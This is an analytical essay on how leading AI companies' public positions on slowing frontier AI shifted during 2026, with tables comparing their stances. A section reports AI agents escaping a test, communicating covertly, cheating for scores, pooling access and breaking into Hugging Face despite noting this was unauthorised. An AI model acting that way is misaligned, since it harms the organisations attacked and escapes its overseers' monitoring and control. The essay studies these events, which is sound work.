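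Favaro and Clark also explained why even very fast automation might not make research as a whole equally fast. If Claude does nine tenths of a project instantly and people need their usual time for the rest, the project can go at most ten times as fast. Anthropic had already run into this limit, because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Favaro and Clark still thought progress was unlikely to stall, and they wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing it.

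Three months later Amodei gave AI's growing role in building AI as the first of two reasons for slowing down. METR, an outside group, reached a similar conclusion about the acceleration in November. But it can't have surprised Amodei much, because he had predicted in January 2025 that AI systems would help to build better ones, and OpenAI had made an automated researcher a target that October. Seeing his forecast come true would have made him more confident in it, but he had less to revise than someone who hadn't expected it. The evidence did give him more to show sceptics. In June he called the power and risks of AI "undeniable", which suggests he was trying to persuade people he had so far failed to convince, more than settling a doubt of his own.

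### Agents in other people's systems

The incidents were harder to foresee in detail. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, and that it had happened during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it applies to public products, to find out how capable the models were. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies' security teams made contact.

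OpenAI's account of what it had learned changed over the following weeks. In July it said the "primary lesson" was that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities, and listed tighter controls and better monitoring. On 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called the incident "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world" and accepted that keeping safeguards ahead of risk might mean "pacing capabilities when needed". According to CyberScoop, OpenAI now considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

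The investigation gives some reason for the stronger language. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the agents' behaviour:

- They cheated to earn a better score, a habit that training had reinforced.
- They rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.
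- They found ways to communicate when they were supposed to work separately.
- They adopted goals from one another. Some stopped working on their own task and gathered access and information for the group.

Several agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on anyway, which misunderstood instructions can't explain. Their behaviour is closer to the loss of control that the 2023 signatories feared than anything a chatbot had done, although the agents were pursuing a test score and people stopped them within days.

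A less alarming reading is that OpenAI was careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know what this meant. Alberto mentions both readings, uncontrollable technology and ordinary negligence, and considers the choice irrelevant to whether the danger is real. But it affects what the companies should have concluded, because negligence calls for better procedures, and only a failure of alignment gives much reason to slow the development of stronger models. OpenAI's findings partly support both readings.

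The most detailed outside check was a 91-page report on the agents' behaviour by METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, so the report can't settle how much the company should have noticed in May.

At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Infobae quotes Amodei blaming his company's incidents partly on imperfect filtering of broken training environments. In mid-September the two companies revealed six more attacks after press reports. Most of the intrusions had happened months earlier without the developers' knowledge, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. The late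 discovery is more worrying than the number of attacks, because a company that doesn't know what its models are doing has no reason to change what it says about them.

### Before and after July

Much of the renewed warning came before any of these disclosures, as a comparison of each company's statements shows.

| Company | Before 16 July 2026 | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January: "real danger" from superhuman AI; June: an option to slow down, and a power to block models | September: slow down now, with evaluators inside the company |
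| OpenAI | November 2025: should the field slow down?; June: an international body able to slow development | August: pacing "when needed"; September: mandatory safety rules |
| Google DeepMind | 14 July: Hassabis proposes a body that can coordinate a slowdown | September: Hassabis, by then its chair, backs pacing |
| Microsoft | June: Nadella criticises rivals' alarming forecasts | September: Nadella welcomes "deliberate pacing" |
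| Meta | July 2025: "novel safety concerns" | August: no policy that delays releases "even by a month"; September: each company looks after itself |

The incidents cannot have caused the statements in the first column unless executives knew about them early. OpenAI's agents began misbehaving in May, three weeks before Altman and Pachocki called for an organisation that could slow development. If the company's account is accurate, its leaders didn't yet understand what its staff had seen. Hassabis published his plan the day after the attack ended, two days before anyone disclosed it.

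The incidents fit the changes in the second column better. Before July, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the world to be able to slow down at some later date. By September, Amodei wanted to slow down immediately and Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Both cited Hugging Face in explaining this change in urgency.

Meta's response is the main difficulty for the view that new evidence changed what the companies believed. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each seen one of their own models break into another organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic went on to support a slower pace across the industry, while Zuckerberg opposed any coordinated slowdown.

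People who start from different beliefs can all learn from the same evidence and still respond to it differently. Suppose an incident like this is four times as likely if AI is hard to control as it is if AI is easy to control. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AI is hard to control should now think 80%, while someone who thought 10% should move only to about 31%. The second person has learned just as much but may still oppose a slowdown. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how likely such incidents are under either assumption. Zuckerberg's emphasis did change in this direction when he added loss of control to his list of dangers that August.

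People often saw the incident as support for what they already wanted, though, which is suspicious. Amodei saw a reason for pacing, and Zuckerberg saw an example of open models helping defenders. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is sharing open models, said it proved what his company had long believed, that AI safety "will be solved in the open". The companies had treated DeepSeek's R1 the same way a year earlier. The incident probably changed few minds about policy, even if it frightened people.

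### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day. The signatories include Amodei and several of his co-founders, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

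The signatories thought the world lacked the means to slow frontier AI deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to do so. Some press coverage described a stronger request. CBS News ran the headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, and a columnist in Deseret News (2026) summarised the request as slowing down until people can be sure of controlling the models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted a pause to be possible but did not want one.

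The letter is good evidence that worry was widespread among staff and reached the top of the companies. Only 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the superintelligence statement nine months earlier, but that statement called for a ban, so the letter's milder request may explain most of the difference. The letter is weaker evidence that the incident caused the worry. The signatories began with the companies' belief that they might soon automate AI research, and Anthropic had raised that subject in June and made almost the same request. A week would also have been very little time to gather over a thousand signatures at rival companies, so the organisers may have started before OpenAI's disclosure.

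O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, wrote that he had signed because he agreed with the letter, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that people who suggested ulterior motives, such as hype or regulatory capture, were partly afraid of what it would mean if the signatories were serious. His account covers only the people he knows, but it does count against the idea that employees were repeating a sales pitch. It doesn't show why their employers endorsed the letter. Endorsing it required nothing of the companies, because it called for government action and did not call on any company to slow down.

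By mid-August there were 1,376 signatures, at least a quarter of them anonymous. The columnist in Deseret News found this remarkable. It suggests that hundreds of people thought signing by name might harm them, even though their chief executives or chief scientists had signed.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving AI. According to Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, he thought many OpenAI staff had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the risk well but believed that if they held back, someone less careful would get there first. He thought warning shots like the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements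 between American developers easier to reach.

Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw the posts. The figure more likely counts views, many by the same people. Either way, his audience was far larger than those of earlier defectors. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million.

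Coxon said little that was new, so Lichtenberg looked to changes in public opinion to explain the size of the audience. A majority had come to oppose data centres early in 2026, and people who already disliked the industry were more willing to believe the worst of it. He also considered an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible mainly because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

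The replies from Coxon's colleagues matter more. Evan Hubinger, who had planned the "paperclip" experiment in 2023 and now leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" and soon left as well. He told Reuters that nobody could oversee the models at the scale the company was training them. Both men had access to the company's research and had no obvious commercial reason to embarrass it shortly before it sold shares.

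Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after the resignation. Infobae noticed that he repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him. The timing suggests that the public reaction influenced at least when he published, but he probably didn't get the idea from it. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Altman replied to him that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

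### A new estimate, or a new willingness to state it

Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements changed partly because it had become easier to say what they already thought. This is one person's account. He named nobody, and he has strong views about what the companies should do. But his account matches what Hendrycks said in 2023 about leaders who had shared their worries only privately.

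Amodei's June essay is firmer evidence that a company can ask for less than its leaders think necessary. In it he admitted that the measures Anthropic had supported until then "are not enough". He explained that few policymakers would have listened to calls for more, and that nobody knew what form the risks would take. By the time he asked for binding rules in 2026, both his audience and the evidence had changed.

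The September statements look more like a change in what executives were willing to say than in what they believed. Five chief executives expressed support for a slower pace or outside checks within a few days of each other, right after Coxon's posts had spread. New evidence would seldom reach five companies in the same week. OpenAI had published its findings on Hugging Face more than two weeks earlier, and it had begun releasing Astra on 3 September even though, according to Reuters, it admitted at the launch that it was increasingly unable to control or monitor its systems. It was also safer for the other executives to support Amodei than it would have been to speak first.

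Some estimates also seem to have really changed, mostly on particular technical questions. Pachocki's doubts about chain-of-thought monitoring could only have come from recent models. OpenAI found that severe cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during the training of the model that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei's new view of the value of extra time also depended on having models that actually misbehave. In November he wrote in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his theory of how to make AI go well "remains the same today, but now everything is happening faster". By his own account, the evidence had changed his view of how much time was left more than his view of the danger.

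## Did the companies' stated views converge?

By the autumn of 2026, leaders of rival companies were describing the danger of AI in similar words, but similar wording doesn't show that they had come to agree. Their views converged if companies that used to answer a question differently now give the same answer. The question has to be precise enough that someone could answer no. Every company would say that AI should be developed responsibly, so their agreement on that isn't evidence of convergence.

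Companies can endorse the same slogan without agreeing on a policy, which would settle who has to do what, when, and what happens to a company that refuses. "Pace the frontier" began as something close to a slogan. Amodei asked for "adequate time" to make models safe, but one company could agree and delay a model by a week while another agreed and delayed it by a year.

### Six companies and five questions

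Five questions are specific enough to compare:

- **Danger:** is extinction or loss of control a serious possibility?
- **Rules:** should binding national rules apply to frontier developers?
- **Pace:** should the industry deliberately slow down?
- **Chips:** should the United States restrict exports of advanced chips to China?
- **Open models:** should developers let anyone download their most powerful models?

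No company answered all five in a single month, so the table uses statements that a company or its leaders made within four months of each date. "Divided" means leaders of the same company took opposing positions, and that company adds no answer to the count. A blank means none of the statements compared gives a clear answer, though the company may have given one elsewhere.

| Question and date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI | Distinct answers |
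|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, June 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Divided | Yes | 2 from 6 companies |
| Danger, Feb 2025 | | Yes | Yes | | | Yes | 1 from 3 |
| Danger, Dec 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a fixable fault | Yes | 2 from 6 |
| Rules, June 2023 | Yes | Yes | | | | Yes | 1 from 3 |
| Rules, Feb 2025 | No | If evidence shows a need | To fill gaps in the law | | | | 3 from 3 |
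| Rules, Dec 2026 | Yes | Yes | After a voluntary trial | No | | | 3 from 4 |
| Pace, June 2023 | Near superintelligence | No | | | | Yes | 3 from 3 |
| Pace, Feb 2025 | No | | No | | | | 1 from 2 |
| Pace, Dec 2026 | Yes | Yes | Divided | No | Yes | Yes | 2 from 6 |
| Chips, June 2023 | | | | | | | 0 from 0 |
| Chips, Feb 2025 | Keep, with fewer limits on allies | Tighten | Lighten | | | | 3 from 3 |
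| Chips, Dec 2026 | Tighten | Tighten | | | | | 1 from 2 |
| Open models, June 2023 | Below a threshold | | | Yes | | | 2 from 2 |
| Open models, Feb 2025 | | | | Yes | | | 1 from 1 |
| Open models, Dec 2026 | | | After tests | Some | | | 2 from 2 |

The number of distinct answers is misleading without the number of companies that gave them. In February 2025, the companies that had clearly answered the question about danger agreed with each other, as did those that had clearly answered the question about pace, but there were only three companies in the first group and two in the second. The companies' answers filled 14 of the table's 30 cells in June 2023, 12 in February 2025 and 20 in December 2026, so the table covers more of their views at the end than in the middle.

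The companies' views on the danger of AI moved closer together. In 2023, Meta's Yann LeCun dismissed fears about it, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella was unworried, although two of his senior scientists signed the extinction statement. By the end of 2026, none of the companies still denied the danger. Their agreement was loose, though, because Zuckerberg considered the concentration of power a greater threat than loss of control, and Nadella described agents breaking into other systems as a bug that engineers should stop and fix.

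The companies' views on binding rules moved apart. The three leaders who answered the question in 2023 all supported such rules, though Altman wanted licences, Amodei wanted safety tests, and Musk had signed a letter calling for governments to impose a pause if the companies refused one. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic again wanted binding rules, but Hassabis wanted a voluntary stage before tests became compulsory, and Zuckerberg thought customers and the courts would keep companies careful.

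OpenAI and Anthropic converged more clearly than the industry as a whole. In early 2025 they gave different answers to the questions on rules and chips. By December 2026 their answers matched on danger, rules, pace and chips. Neither gave a clear answer at that point on open models, where Meta's interests differ most from theirs.

### Nine hours on 12 September

The strongest sign of agreement across the industry came on a single Saturday. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Washington time. Musk replied about an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Berkowitz concluded that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. He also wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 pause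 letter.

Amodei's three steps were outside evaluators, then agreements among democracies, then agreements with authoritarian governments. The people who backed him endorsed much less than this.

- **Musk** wrote "Dario is right". He did not mention any of the steps, and it is impossible to tell from his three words whether he was agreeing with the diagnosis, the plan or both.
- **Altman** agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and The New Indian Express reports that he said OpenAI intended to adopt evaluators with employee-like access. That is Amodei's first step. He did not say how much slower OpenAI should go.
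- **Hassabis** wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed work. He did not say which details.

On 13 September, Nadella added his support for embedded evaluators and "deliberate pacing". In the passages the press quoted, none of the four mentioned a numerical limit on progress or an agreement with China, so their posts support Amodei's general direction more than his plan.

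In an interview with Fortune that day, Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision might cost OpenAI money, which makes it better evidence of his priorities than his post, though a company can have several reasons to delay going public.

David Sacks wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down on their own, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Both companies later delayed some training, which partly met his challenge. But a company that slows down alone can decide for itself when to speed up again, so meeting his challenge would not show whether the two companies would accept a common rule.

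The investor Gene Munster doubted that the endorsements would change much, comparing the proposed slowdown to going from 200 miles an hour to 195, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective", he wrote. His objection applies most strongly to Amodei's second step, because leading developers that agreed on how fast each could go might also protect their positions against newcomers.

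### Zuckerberg and Huang

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown three days later, but like Altman he supported independent evaluators, so their positions were closer than the contrast between their posts suggests. Altman promised evaluators the same access as an employee, while Meta's evaluators may have had much less. The two men disagreed mainly about whether companies should act together.

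Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, dissented more loudly. On 14 September President Trump phoned him while he was on stage at a Los Angeles conference, and Huang held his microphone to the phone for the audience to hear. Trump said a slowdown would help China, and Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." He later told CBS that the United States should move "as fast as we can", according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, but added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products.

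Huang also told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Dina (*Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026) contrasts this with his remark a few weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, because a company can lose control of an experiment without endangering humanity. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that around the time of the conference he still thought laboratories could slow down or pause on their own when they no longer controlled their work. He praised Jacob Coxon's courage in speaking up but called doomsday predictions unscientific.

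Tiền Phong points out that Nvidia gains directly when companies build more data centres, so Huang would have a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown even if he were right about the danger. Zuckerberg accepted that people might lose control of AI, while Huang dismissed the most extreme version of that fear, yet both wanted each company to manage its own pace. Agreement about policy therefore doesn't imply agreement about the danger, or vice versa.

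### Two essays on 30 November

OpenAI and Anthropic published their next proposals within hours of each other. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* described both as calls to limit systems that could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. That description is accurate, but the proposals differ in ways that would matter to anyone writing a law.

| | Altman and Brockman for OpenAI | Amodei for Anthropic |
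|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | How far superintelligence may exceed people; progress past capability thresholds without safeguards | Use of a much stronger model to build its successor; training or deployment without matching safeguards |
| Who sets it | Developers agree on standards; society decides how far AI may exceed people | Law sets the duties; a qualified agency sets thresholds and can extend the wait between models |
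| How to measure it | Perplexity together with other evaluations | Tests for biological, cyber and national security dangers and for loss of control; a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| What a developer must show | At the first threshold, that it can monitor the model | That safety and security have kept up with capability |
| Whether the state enforces it | No mention | Yes, by blocking training, internal use or release |

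Amodei's proposal and Altman and Brockman's overlap most on thresholds. Both would let a developer build a more capable model only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei preferred thresholds to a cap on computing power and did not propose values for them. Altman and Brockman did not propose values either.

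If a developer finished a model that passed a threshold and its staff couldn't reliably monitor what it did, Amodei's proposal would let an agency order the company to stop training or using it. Under OpenAI's essay, other developers could object that the company had broken a common standard, but Altman and Brockman did not explain what would happen next. Amodei said he wanted compulsion because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by thezvi.

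OpenAI's essay doesn't reflect its whole position, though, because the company had already asked for laws elsewhere. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's September requests: testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports, and evaluations that a model must pass before release. These overlap substantially with Amodei's first two principles. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in October to support requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024, contained similar requirements.

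OpenAI has proposed a measure, perplexity, but no agency to apply it. Amodei's proposed agency lacks a measure, so its regulators could use perplexity as one sign that a new model is strong enough to need a waiting period.

The two companies disagree more clearly about state regulation. Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal law. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's strategist called state-by-state regulation "reverse federalism" and that a super PAC Brockman helps fund was trying to override state AI laws.

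OpenAI's position on a US House bill may show whether that disagreement survives. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed a federal plan for outside reviews, apparently the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the outline would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. If OpenAI supports the bill in that form, it will have accepted Amodei's position on the states.

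The essays also differ on whether alignment would be enough. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, while Altman and Brockman want a limit even on a perfectly aligned superintelligence. On this question, OpenAI's stated view in 2026 was more restrictive than Anthropic's. Amodei's waiting period would slow AI's progress but would not set a level at which it has to stop.

### The same export bills

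The companies agree most closely on chips. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, relays a Bloomberg report of 12 November that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls. Three bills were involved, and Anthropic had already backed all of them in public:

- **The Chip Security Act** would require exported chips to have a means of checking their location, where feasible. Exporters would have to report credible signs that someone had diverted chips or tampered with their security.
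- **The MATCH Act** would press allied countries to limit sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and would extend American restrictions to some foreign equipment if they did not.
- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences for selling chips to China. A House committee advanced it in January by 42 votes to 2.

OpenAI's reason had changed as well. In March 2025 it cited the race with China mainly to argue for lighter regulation at home. By late 2026 it was arguing that an American lead in chips gives developers more room to pace AI responsibly and governments more time to strengthen oversight, as Amodei had argued in January 2026. The companies therefore agree on both the bills and the reasons for them, which is stronger evidence of convergence than agreement on the bills alone.

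OpenAI, however, was hesitant to support chip controls. Semafor described it as warming to the bills after initial reluctance, and Politico reported in October that it had become quieter in its lobbying for strict limits. Its support became public at an unusually easy time to back chip controls, on the day Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia during a scandal that had drawn attention to Nvidia's dealings with China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its board.

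These laws would also mainly bind other companies. Nvidia and equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan would lose sales, while OpenAI and Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competition. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many views about AI safety are sincere, but he told Tom's Hardware that companies like these "don't have huge moats". Its article, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, also cites a Mozilla estimate that open models, many of them Chinese, were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

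### Agreement on danger, disagreement on rules

One reading of this record is that the companies have come to agree about the danger. Meta and Microsoft, which had resisted the warnings of 2023, now treat loss of control as a problem that needs work. Four companies support a slower pace, and a fifth is divided. On this reading, their remaining arguments are ordinary ones about how to deal with the danger.

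The other reading is that the companies stop agreeing when a rule would bind them. Musk endorsed a slowdown without accepting any obligation. Altman and Nadella supported evaluators, whom a company can invite in on its own terms. OpenAI and Anthropic most readily backed the same bills when most of the costs would fall on chipmakers and their suppliers.

For the six companies as a group, the table supports the second reading. Their stated views on danger moved closer together, but the four that answered the question about rules in December 2026 gave three different answers. The change on pace is smaller than it looks, because most of the companies that said yes have not accepted a specific limit set by anyone else.

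The second reading does not fit Anthropic, which asked for a law that would let regulators halt its own models and make it wait before using them to build better ones. It does not fully fit OpenAI either, since evaluations before release would bind the market leader's own products. A cynic can reply that asking for a law commits a company to little while Congress hasn't passed one, and that each company prefers rules it already follows. The companies' actions when the FRONTIER Act comes to a vote would be a better test.

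Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit evaluators, so their stated policies match on this point. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, judged that by December neither company was giving evaluators the full access an employee has, because both had trade secrets to protect. He also doubted that a legal duty to publish risk assessments would make all companies behave alike. He noted that Anthropic had already written one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy, and he could not think of a requirement that Meta or xAI would find hard to get round.
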